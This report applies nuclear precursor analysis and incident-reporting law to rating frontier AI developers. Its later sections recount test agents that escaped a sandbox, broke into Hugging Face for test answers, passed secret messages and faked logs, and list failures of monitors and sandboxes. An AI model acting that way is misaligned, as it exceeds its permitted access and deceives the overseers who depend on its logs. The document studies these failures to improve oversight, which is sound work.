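If an event such as an emergency shutdown disturbed the plant, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that core damage would follow. If staff only found broken equipment, analysts calculate how much the chance of core damage rose while it was broken. An event normally counts as a precursor if the figure is at least one in a million. It is "important" from one in 10,000 and "significant" from one in 1,000. Only four events between 1990 and 2024 were significant, the last of them at Davis-Besse in 2002.

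The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026. According to the previous edition, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Screeners dropped 141, and the other 24 yielded nine precursors. An inspection finding revealed the tenth precursor of the year, a generator failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana for which there was no event report. Even this strict regime has gaps because the reporting rules usually do not cover the failure of one of several parallel systems.

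### A worked event tree

In February 1996 a transformer shorted out during a storm at the Catawba plant in South Carolina, and one reactor lost grid power. Both emergency diesel generators started, but a circuit breaker failed to close, so only one supplied power. Operators closed the breaker after 2 hours and 25 minutes. The NRC estimated the conditional core damage probability at 2 in 1,000.

A much simplified tree shows where such a figure comes from. Its probabilities are invented to give a result close to the NRC's. Suppose the second generator fails one time in 20. If it does, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can keep the fuel cool for some hours, but this pump fails one time in 10. Either way, the crew must restore electricity. They fail one time in 50 if the pump is running and three times in 10 if it isn't, because they then have much less time.

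| After the grid and the first generator have failed | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second generator works | 0.95 | Safe |
| Generator fails, pump works, crew restores power in time | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.0441 | Safe |
| Generator fails, pump works, crew is too late | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0009 | Core damage |
| Generator fails, pump fails, crew restores power in time | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.0035 | Safe |
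| Generator fails, pump fails, crew is too late | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015 | Core damage |

The two bad paths total 0.0024, or about 1 in 400. If the first generator had been in working order too, with its own 1 in 20 chance of failing, the total would have been 0.00012. The faulty breaker therefore made the estimated risk from the storm 20 times as high. If the same maintenance mistake had also raised the second generator's chance of failing to 1 in 5, the estimate would have been nearly 1 in 100.

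The same tree can estimate the risk from a fault in equipment that was never needed while it was broken. Suppose staff find that a generator has been out of action for 94 days, as at Waterford, and that the grid fails about once in 30 years. The chance of a grid failure in those 94 days is about 0.9 per cent. Multiplying it by the extra danger from the broken generator (0.0024 minus 0.00012) gives roughly 2 in 100,000, well above the threshold. If staff had found the fault after two days, the result would have been about 4 in 10 million, and the event would not have counted. A plant that looks for its own faults and finds them quickly is therefore safer on this measure, even though the generator broke in both cases.

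### Why a count of precursors misleads

Hunter lists 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total estimated risk, so each was on average nearly 70 times as serious as one of the other 72. A company with a hundred events estimated at one in a million each would look a hundred times worse on a simple count than a company with one event estimated at one in 1,000, but it would have a tenth of the estimated risk.

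Counts also depend on the rules for listing events. The 2024 list includes one failed generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania twice, once for each reactor. It also includes a loss of grid power at the South Texas Project, with a core damage probability of 4 in a million. It omits a transformer fire at Waterford that March, which analysts put at 6 in a million, because disturbances at that plant count only if the probability is at least 18 in a million.

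Adding up the probabilities is better than counting precursors, but a few large estimates then determine the total. Hunter found no statistically significant trend in the yearly total and took the lack of any rising trend among precursors as a sign that operators manage risk effectively. Ten years of data are weak support for that conclusion, because two events made up most of the risk and a single storm could have changed the result.

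The estimates are also only as complete as the plant models. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all of the models in December 2017 and began to consider high winds in 2020. Most models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts must assess those separately. A plant's estimated risk can therefore rise because an analyst has included another hazard, even if the plant itself hasn't changed.

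The operating record allows a rough check of precursor estimates. Sattison gives two early estimates of the rate of severe core damage, 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years from the precursors of 1969–1979 and 0.16 per 1,000 from those of 1980–1981. At the first rate, 95 reactors would together average one accident about every five years. American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without one, which by the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate at about 0.75 per 1,000. The first rate clearly did not last, which fits the many changes plants made after Three Mile Island. The record is compatible with the second rate, but also with a rate ten times lower.

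### Testing a plant's rating against its precursors

The NRC also rates each reactor in one of five categories, based on its inspection findings and performance indicators. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top category and the other five were in the second (Nuclear News, *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors*, 2026). A researcher might try to show that reactors in the second category have more precursors than those in the top one.

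The NRC's reactor ratings and its precursor results share much of their data. Inspectors grade a finding about reactor safety by colour, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page shows that the colours stand for the same probabilities as the precursor results. Green means less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. If the inspectors' assessment covers everything that was wrong at the time, the precursor programme adopts their colour. A white finding can also move a reactor into the second rating category. Eight of the ten precursors of 2024 came from findings above green, so a correlation between precursors and ratings would largely show that the NRC had used the same number twice. This problem, known as criterion contamination, arises in nuclear power even though the industry has far better data than AI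 has.

The two reactors of the South Texas Project show that a reactor's category is a poor guide to which reactor came closer to core damage. In 2024, unit 2 had one precursor, which came from an inspection finding, and unit 1 had two, which the NRC analysed separately. For 2025, unit 2 was in the second category because of poor maintenance instructions, and unit 1 was in the first. This may be reasonable, since the category is meant to reflect how well the operator performs, and an operator is not necessarily to blame for losing power from the grid.

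Conversely, both reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee fell into the second category because the operator had neglected the public address system. That system matters in an emergency, but its failure does not cause the fuel to overheat.

A fairer test would use only the precursors that did not come from inspection findings, about half of the decade's total, but few reactors are badly rated. Counting all precursors, at ten a year spread evenly over 95 reactors, five reactors would have about three in five years. If those five were three times as dangerous as the rest, they would have about seven. Researchers could usually tell three from seven, but excluding the precursors that came from inspection findings would double the time needed to ten years. The staff survey that Morrow and colleagues compared with plant performance would be a better score to test, since it gave every site a different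 result and did not depend on inspectors.

### Fewer precursors, fewer inspections

The NRC recently decided to inspect reactors less, partly because of the number of precursors. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, cited a fall of about 60 per cent in the yearly count over 25 years among the reasons for the change. The commissioners adopted a version of the plan in March 2026. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, it and related changes cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent.

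Half of the precursors begin as inspection findings, so cutting inspections may lower the count even if the plants do not become safer, and the lower count would then seem to justify the cuts. King's argument has other support, however. Emergency shutdowns, which nobody can overlook, are about half as common as in the early 2000s. King also attributes much of the fall in serious findings to modifications that made any single failure less dangerous, which would be an improvement in safety.

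In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell supported most of the NRC staff's plan but objected to abolishing a team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems. The staff had proposed this partly because the inspection had produced no white findings in ten years. Crowell replied that the inspection was meant to catch weaknesses before they became serious, and he wanted to keep it on a three-year cycle. He also asked the staff to set out, by the end of 2026, what evidence would show that the cuts had done harm. A rater who changes a score could usefully set out such evidence in advance, since bad results are easy to explain away afterwards.

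### What AI developers could copy

The nuclear programme began with crude models. Its first analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports using two standard sets of event trees, one for each type of reactor, and only four kinds of starting event. In 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. By 1997, no events were set aside for these reasons. Raters of AI developers can also start with imperfect models, although they should expect to set aside many events at first.

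They would have more trouble replacing the conditions that made the programme work. Reactors are similar enough for analysts to pool their failure rates, and operators are required to report. Frontier developers run different systems and replace them often. A developer's account of a near miss may also omit the barrier failure that would embarrass it most.

The precedent is weaker for security. The NRC excludes security-related event reports from its precursor programme, and a 2024 security finding at the Millstone plant in Connecticut fell outside the programme's scope. Thieves also look for the weakest barrier, so analysts who build an event tree for the theft of model weights would have to estimate the probability of each branch for a particular kind of attacker, and revise those estimates whenever attackers learned something new.

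Precursor analysis suits incident response better than failures of evaluation, because the calculation directly includes how long a fault lasts. If an agent with excessive access runs for three hours instead of three weeks, it has less opportunity to do harm, and a rater can measure the difference. But suppose a developer learns a month after release that its tests missed a model's ability to help with a pathogen. An analyst can list what else would have had to go wrong for harm to occur, including a malicious user, a failed filter and success in the laboratory, but has almost no failure rates for estimating the probability of each.

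### Why more reports can mean better safety

Inspectors cannot sit in every cockpit, so aviation depends more on people reporting their own mistakes. American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually not impose a fine or suspension.

The number of near-miss reports is a poor measure of danger because reporting rates differ. Suppose one airline has 100 near misses a year and its pilots report a fifth of them, while another has 60 and its pilots report four fifths. The first airline files 20 reports and the second files 48. An insurer that based premiums on the number of reports would charge the safer airline more, and both airlines would soon report fewer near misses.

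The definition is also broad. International rules, as Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business quotes them, cover any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". That includes everything from a trivial slip to a near collision between two airliners, so two airlines' reports can describe very different events.

Pilots do not report all mistakes equally. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, an analysis of 2,208 voluntary reports from commercial pilots in Europe, found that the number of reports varied with the type of mistake. Reports of incidents caused by bad decisions offered the least to learn from. Perhaps pilots find it easier to admit to setting a dial wrongly than to explain a decision to land in a storm. Confidentiality helped with learning, but raters cannot use reports to compare airlines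 once the names have been removed.

### Surviving a near miss can breed complacency

Even an honest report improves safety only if someone acts on it. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether American airlines learn from close calls. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but improved after near misses only when the signs of major danger were obvious. Madsen told the newspaper that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world but may overlook seemingly harmless ones, so other industries presumably do worse.

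Dillon and Tinsley published an experiment on the same weakness in 2008. They asked people whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck its wheels. Those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms were much more willing to drive on, although they estimated the danger to be the same as other participants did. In later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next hazard and took greater risks, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015).

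Precursor analysis counters this habit by requiring analysts to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed. In the earlier example of an intruder copying a model's weights, suppose the automatic cut-off fails and the engineer, who overlooks one intruder in five, notices just in time. The staff may remember that their security worked, but an analyst would record a one in five chance of losing the weights, ten times the chance in an ordinary attempt where the intruder still has to pass both barriers.

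### The dispute over Heinrich's triangle

Safety managers have long used a simpler rule to relate minor accidents to serious ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. The ratio, drawn as a triangle with major injuries at the top and harmless accidents at the base, seems to imply that a company can reduce major injuries by reducing harmless accidents. Later critics could not check the ratio because Heinrich's original records were no longer available.

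The nuclear figures are hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio of serious to small events. By Sattison's count, 10 of the 33 precursors at or above one in a million in 1987 were also at or above one in 10,000. Between 2015 and 2024, the figure was 2 of 74. Sattison warns against reading trends into the older figures because the methods changed so much, and better models may explain part of the difference. But a ratio that falls from about one in three to one in 37 is no basis for predicting the number of serious events from the number of small ones.

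There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that sites with more minor incidents are more likely to have a death later. Yorio and Moore reported this pattern in 2018 from records of more than 25,000 American mining establishments. Whether the incident counts formed a triangle, with fewer incidents at each higher level of severity, depended on how the researchers defined severity. Minor incidents can therefore help an insurer decide which sites to visit. But they are a poor basis for a discount, because a company can earn one by preventing the easiest incidents, or by not reporting them, without making a catastrophe less likely. An insurer with good enough data would do better to reward a fall in the summed probabilities of catastrophe, if someone other than the insured company calculated them.

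## Incident and near-miss records for frontier AI

Analysts at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission can estimate how close a reactor came to disaster because the law requires its operator to report faults. Frontier AI has several incident collections, but none is comparable to these reports. Most leave out near misses, and outsiders seldom learn how much AI use the incidents came from.

### What the public collections contain

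Researchers have not agreed on what incident records should include. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, but notes that no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, counts only events with consequences such as injury, property loss or disruption to critical infrastructure. If an automatic cut-off stops an intruder who is copying a model's weights, the event counts as an incident only under the 2025 definition.

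The publicly searchable AI Incident Database holds more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI systems in use. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news stories. Both depend largely on outsiders noticing that something went wrong, so they are more likely to include a chatbot's bad advice than a failed theft inside a developer. They also contain more reports about famous companies, because those companies' mistakes make news.

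Developers know far more about incidents involving their models than outsiders do, and they publish some of it. A system card, the report a company issues with a new model, may describe a test in which the model misbehaved. Misuse reports describe customers whom the company caught using its models for fraud or hacking. Because many of those attempts failed, misuse reports are the public's closest equivalent to near-miss records. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and readers cannot tell how many similar ones it left out or never noticed.

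### What California requires

California's SB 53 obliges frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds:

- Someone gets at a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
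- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

Only the deception category can include a near miss. Under this law, a developer that discovers thieves have copied its best model does not have to report the theft until it leads to injury or catastrophic harm. Legislators amended the bill to narrow some of the categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

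The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so imminent danger does not by itself make an event reportable.

A report to California must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. An NRC analyst would also want to know which barriers failed, for how long, and what else was not working at the time. California's form doesn't require these details, although a developer may file an amended report when it learns more.

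The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of official reports, lists that date as the first deadline and shows no summary filed so far. The public therefore does not know whether developers have made any reports, or how many. The summaries will not name companies, so they cannot be used to rate them. They could provide a base rate for the whole industry, but only if someone also measured how much the industry's models were used.

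### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. The shared definition makes the three states' figures easier to combine, but any event it excludes will be missing from all three. New York differs mainly in its reporting deadline, which is 72 hours.

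The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is closer to what a precursor analyst needs. Under the code, developers must report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. They have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must also explain the chain of events and its root cause, and mention related patterns such as near misses. Arnold and Llerena point out that the European Commission can share such information with foreign governments under confidentiality agreements. The best record of frontier AI incidents may therefore be one that independent researchers can't read.

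The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. It found that fewer than 30 per cent of the countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment itself uses process indicators, since it scores whether a country has a reporting system, not which incidents the system has recorded.

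### The breach that California's law did not cover

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack by running agents built on them in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Nobody was injured, and the financial damage was limited.

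Arnold and Llerena checked the breach against the deception category, the only one that might apply. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but in July outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an attack on a real company. The condition of materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because a breach that caused little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

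An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. Mission Local reports that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that the breach involved deception, although it might still not meet the condition about catastrophic risk.

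Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only after a developer has established such facts, when reporting is supposed to produce them. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control whether or not anyone is hurt, and would sometimes accept a brief notice first, with details to follow. The Office replies that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. It has a point, since an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, notes that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information, and urges the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

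Many of the events that worried experts in 2026 happened before the models were released to the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the governor requested, recommended incident reporting mainly as a way to learn what models do after release. In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should also require developers to monitor models during training and testing for events such as break-ins, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One expert told the reporter that such a rule could also hold back competitors with less money. The monitoring would be useful whether OpenAI wants to improve safety, hold back competitors, or both.

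### What developers disclosed in 2026

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) searched for first-hand reports of agents that went beyond what their operators allowed, or tried to, and found 22 incidents across all developers between January 2025 and September 2026.

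California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that company officials told it of more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents in testing. OpenAI has yet to answer the claims in court, and the state and Bouke may define loss of control differently. But if one company knows of more than 80 cases and Bouke's careful search of the whole field found 22, public reports cover a small sample of the cases developers know about, and outsiders cannot tell how the companies chose which ones to make public.

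The suit also accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says that it published a technical report, commissioned the independent one, notified the organisations affected and set up a process for disclosing further cases. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

Reports can also come late. In one of Bouke's cases, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. The company detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September. A rater who graded OpenAI's security in early August could not have known about the incident, which OpenAI itself had not yet detected.

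Bouke mainly finds that the published record contains too little information to estimate how often agents escape control. The incident reports omit how many attempts the agents made before one succeeded and how many the safeguards blocked. In nine of the 22 reports, it is unclear whether the agent could have finished its task without breaking the rules. This matters because an agent given an impossible task may behave differently from one given a hard task. Bouke also examined 102 published evaluations of agents, and none recorded everything needed for an estimate.

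### An index of incidents and use

Trout and colleagues tried to measure the trend across the industry by building an index of incidents and an index of frontier AI use and comparing the two. They found that use was rising faster than incidents, and tested this result by leaving out one or two components of the calculation at a time.

A falling ratio benefits the average user but not necessarily an insurer. If use grew tenfold while incidents quadrupled, the rate per use would fall by 60 per cent, but the insurer would have four times as many incidents to pay for. Each might also cost more. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and contrast the invented refund policies of 2022 with the wrongful-death cases of 2025.

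They also warn that the incident index mixes actual harms, thwarted misuse, and lawsuits, which can move in opposite directions. The count of thwarted misuse rises when companies get better at catching it, which is an improvement in safety, and lawsuits may arrive years after the harm. The index has weak construct validity because it is hard to say what this mixture measures. It also covers the industry as a whole, so it cannot be used to test whether developers with good safety ratings have fewer incidents than those with bad ones.

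### The breach as a precursor

A precursor analyst would begin the Hugging Face case by listing the barriers and what each one did.

| Barrier | What happened | What an analyst would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The models' training to respect limits | Failed | How often agents in similar tests try to get out |
| Filters that block dangerous hacking | OpenAI had switched them off for the test | How often it runs tests without them, and what share of attacks they would stop |
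| The sandbox | Failed | What share of escape attempts succeed |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Did not prevent the attack | How often staff notice an escape in time to stop it |
| Hugging Face's access controls | Failed | How often agents get past defences of this quality |
| Hugging Face's detection and response | Held | How often a victim notices and removes the agents in time |

According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in without outside help, and OpenAI took several more days to trace the attack to its own tests. A rater should not credit OpenAI's incident response for stopping the attack, and a future victim may respond more slowly.

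OpenAI's monitoring is the hardest barrier to judge. The company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, well before the attack. But the outside investigators could examine only 18 days in June and July, and they had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it investigated and repaired the failures. Arnold and Llerena list other facts that were missing when they wrote, including how hard the sandbox was to escape and how long OpenAI took to detect the breach.

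The analyst then has to explain how such a break-in could become a catastrophe. In one possible path, agents get into a company that runs a vital service, neither the company nor the developer stops them, and they cause harm that the law would count as catastrophic. The figures below are invented, but they show how far reasonable guesses could differ.

| After agents have broken in | Low guess | High guess |
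|---|---|---|
| The victim fails to stop them in time | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| The developer fails as well | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| The agents then cause a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All of these | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 2,500 |

The high estimate is 20,000 times the low one. If the NRC's threshold of one in a million applied here, the breach would count as a precursor under the high estimate, which is 400 times the threshold, but not under the low one, which is one-fiftieth of it.

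Better records would improve the first two rows fairly soon, because break-ins by agents now happen often enough to study. One success by one victim is weak evidence. Under the formula Littlewood and Strigini used for software, it would leave a 1 in 3 chance of failure next time. The two rows also depend on each other, since agents that fake their logs may fool both the developer and the victim.

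Most of the uncertainty is about the last step, from an unstopped break-in to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, researchers would need to observe about 3,000 unstopped break-ins without a catastrophe to show that the chance of one is below 1 in 1,000 per break-in. That estimate would apply to future agents only if they resembled the ones observed. The agents in this case were looking for test answers and fortunately had no reason to damage anything, but nobody had designed that as a safeguard.

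Even without the probabilities, a rater could use the list of barriers to draw up questions for every developer today, such as whether the developer tests models with the filters off, what extra protection it adds when it does, and whether someone who can end the test is watching.

### What a usable record would contain

Bouke proposes a minimum record that would fill many of these gaps, with a separate entry for each attempt by an agent in a test. The entry would show whether the agent could complete the task within the rules, how many attempts it had and whether it knew the limit, whether it tried to go out of bounds, and whether the environment blocked it. It would also show whether the agent tried to stop and whether a monitor ended the run.

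For incident reports, Bouke asks for less:

- whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules
- whether it had a way to stop or ask for help, and used it
- what let it out, such as an open internet connection or an exposed password
- how many agents took part, and how they communicated
- the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure

Entries for failed attempts let readers judge a model's behaviour separately from the safeguards around it. If agents escape a sandbox twice in 100 attempts, the model is badly behaved and the sandbox is fairly good, but if they escape twice in two attempts, the model is better behaved and the sandbox is useless. Readers can't tell which case occurred if a report describes only the two escapes.

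To compare developers, a rater would also have to correct the counts. In a hypothetical example, two companies use the same definition of a near miss, and over a year developer A's staff find 40 in its logs while developer B's staff find 15.

B may list fewer near misses because its staff look less hard. To check, the rater has outsiders search the same logs, and they find 30 near misses at each company. At A, 24 of the 30 were already on the staff's list of 40, so the staff find about 80 per cent and the true total is about 40 / 0.8, or 50. At B, only 3 of the 30 were on the staff's list of 15, so the staff find about 10 per cent and the true total is about 15 / 0.1, or 150. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing some fish and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

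The next correction is for exposure, the amount of activity that could have led to an incident. A's agents worked half a million hours in the year and B's worked three million, so A had 100 near misses per million hours and B had 50.

Finally, severity depends on how many barriers were left. Suppose each remaining barrier would fail one time in ten, independently of the others. A near miss with three barriers left then had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, and one with a single barrier left had a 1 in 10 chance. All of A's near misses had three barriers left. At B, 135 had three left and 15 had only one.

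| Measure | Developer A | Developer B | Looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses the staff found | 40 | 15 | A |
| Estimated total | 50 | 150 | B |
| Per million agent-hours | 100 | 50 | A |
| Expected disasters per million agent-hours | 0.10 | 0.55 | B |

Each correction reverses the companies' ranking. A rater who stopped after any of the first three rows could defend the result but might still charge the wrong company more.

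The corrections also have weaknesses. The estimate for B is rough because it rests on only three shared cases. It also assumes that the staff and the outsiders miss different cases. An agent that hides its tracks well will escape both searches, so the estimate will be too low. Hours of use are a crude measure of exposure, because an hour of drafting emails is much less risky than an hour of hacking tests with the filters off. A record would need to count these two kinds of hours separately. It would also need a rule for large events, since the Hugging Face breach could count as one incident or as 700.

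### Whether to rate companies on these records now

There is a reasonable case for using incident records in ratings now. Ignoring incidents would favour companies with bad records, and some useful facts don't require incident rates. A rater can assess a developer's incident response by checking how long it took to detect a breach, whether it warned the victim, and whether it explained the cause. Trout and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent from medicine, the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data on malpractice claims and used them to develop better practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply. The project was useful because it found out why patients died, which does not require a fair ranking of hospitals.

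Ranking developers by their incident counts is much harder to justify, because the counts partly measure how openly developers report, as they do for airlines. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Criterion contamination also makes the records a poor check on today's ratings.

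An insurer can collect better data without waiting for legislation by writing a reporting duty into its policies. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, and that they combine public incidents with those of their own customers in a shared database. They also propose compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous government database like the one NASA runs for pilots. Forensic reports would cover only events that led to a claim, so a policy would have to require separate reporting of near misses and the hours of agent use over which they occurred. For the first few years, the insurer could give credit for complete reports and thorough investigations without basing the price on the number of incidents.

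## Direct tests of security, evaluations and incident response

A rater can measure how quickly a developer's staff would notice an intruder by hiring people to break in, without waiting for an incident report. Some scholars would go further and have regulators judge companies mainly by results, leaving the choice of practices to others.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, make the fullest case for this view. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. They would therefore divide the work:

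- The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a general principle.
- Private regulators develop the rules, monitoring and testing tools to achieve it. The government licenses them and audits their results.
- Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later.

The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government can revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target, which is meant to stop regulators from competing on leniency. An advantage of using a target is that it rewards anyone who finds a better method. For example, a company would get no credit for a two-person rule on copying model weights if thieves still stole them, and a company with a better defence would not need the rule.

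Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models concerns biological weapons. The government would license firms that specialise in red-teaming, or attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. A firm's work would have to justify "high confidence" that attackers could not get significant help with such a weapon from the model. A group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence, and Hadfield and Clark expect more specific requirements to follow with experience. The proposal therefore begins with expert judgement instead of a number for the kind of harm that matters most here. An insurer would get something like the Future of Life Institute's panel, except that this panel would have test results and could withdraw a licence.

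Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and at most 5 per cent of those it should answer. An inspector can easily check both figures, but a model could pass even if the few forbidden questions it answers are the most dangerous ones.

The market for private regulators could also fail if regulators help their customers cheat or if governments neglect to supervise them, as American authorities did with credit-rating agencies before 2008 and with Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Hadfield and Clark concede that an industry of two or three companies is too small to support several competing regulators. Nine frontier developers may also be too few.

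### Why regulators fall back on management rules

A performance-based rule, such as a limit on factory emissions, sets a result and lets the company choose the method. A management-based rule requires the company to plan how it will deal with its risks. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, analysed management-based rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Most items in AI safety ratings resemble these rules.

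Much of the response to advocates of performance targets comes from Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), he and Thomas Menzies point out that it would be very hard for a company to show it had a lower risk of catastrophe, because catastrophes are complex and rare. Regulators of hazardous industries have therefore become more interested in requiring management systems.

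Coglianese and Crum (2025) extend the argument to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. A regulator can test an AI-assisted brake like any other brake because its purpose is clear. However, a general-purpose model has so many uses that its harmful outputs may be too numerous to list, too hard to define or impossible for an outsider to monitor.

A narrow target can also backfire. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives the example of child-resistant medicine bottles. Early designs met the standard but were so hard to open that adults left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. A strict refusal target for AI might similarly drive legitimate biologists to a model with weaker safeguards.

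Some evidence supports management rules. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which toxic pollution fell in American states that required companies to plan for its prevention, and food poisoning fell after similar rules for food safety. But researchers could measure both outcomes. They also warn that companies may comply only superficially unless somebody audits them. Their argument explains why regulators settle for process requirements when disasters are rare, but not how anyone would know that a particular process works.

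Direct tests can fill part of that gap. In a presentation on regulatory design, Coglianese describes performance-based rules as requiring results at points on the causal path to the final problem. A rater can measure several of these points for frontier AI, although nobody can measure the final problem itself.

### A test for each practice

| Practice | Usual process item | Performance test | Later event that would confirm or refute it |
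|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The company has a policy that limits access to model weights | Independent attackers try to reach the weights, and the rater records how far they get and how long staff take to notice | A real intrusion, and how far the thief gets before staff notice |
| Rigour of evaluation | The company tests for dangerous abilities before release | Outsiders look for what the company missed, and the rater scores the company's recorded forecasts | A more realistic trial, or misuse that the company's tests had ruled out |
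| Incident response | The company has a response plan | The rater starts a harmless fault without warning and times how long staff take to contain it | A real incident, timed in the same way |

Every test in the third column is still a surrogate measure, so the rater should record the matching event in the last column before the test. Otherwise, a company that passed its intrusion exercise and then had its weights stolen could attribute the theft to bad luck.

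### Staged break-ins

Intrusion exercises could replace some of the invented figures in the earlier example of stolen weights, such as the engineer's one in five chance of overlooking an intruder. Suppose hired attackers stage 20 intrusions and the engineer overlooks four. The best estimate is still one in five, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 6 to 44 per cent. If the cut-off fails one time in ten, independently of the engineer, between 0.6 and 4.4 per cent of attempts would succeed, which is a wide range but better than a guess. The exercise would also show whether the attackers who get past the cut-off are the ones the engineer overlooks.

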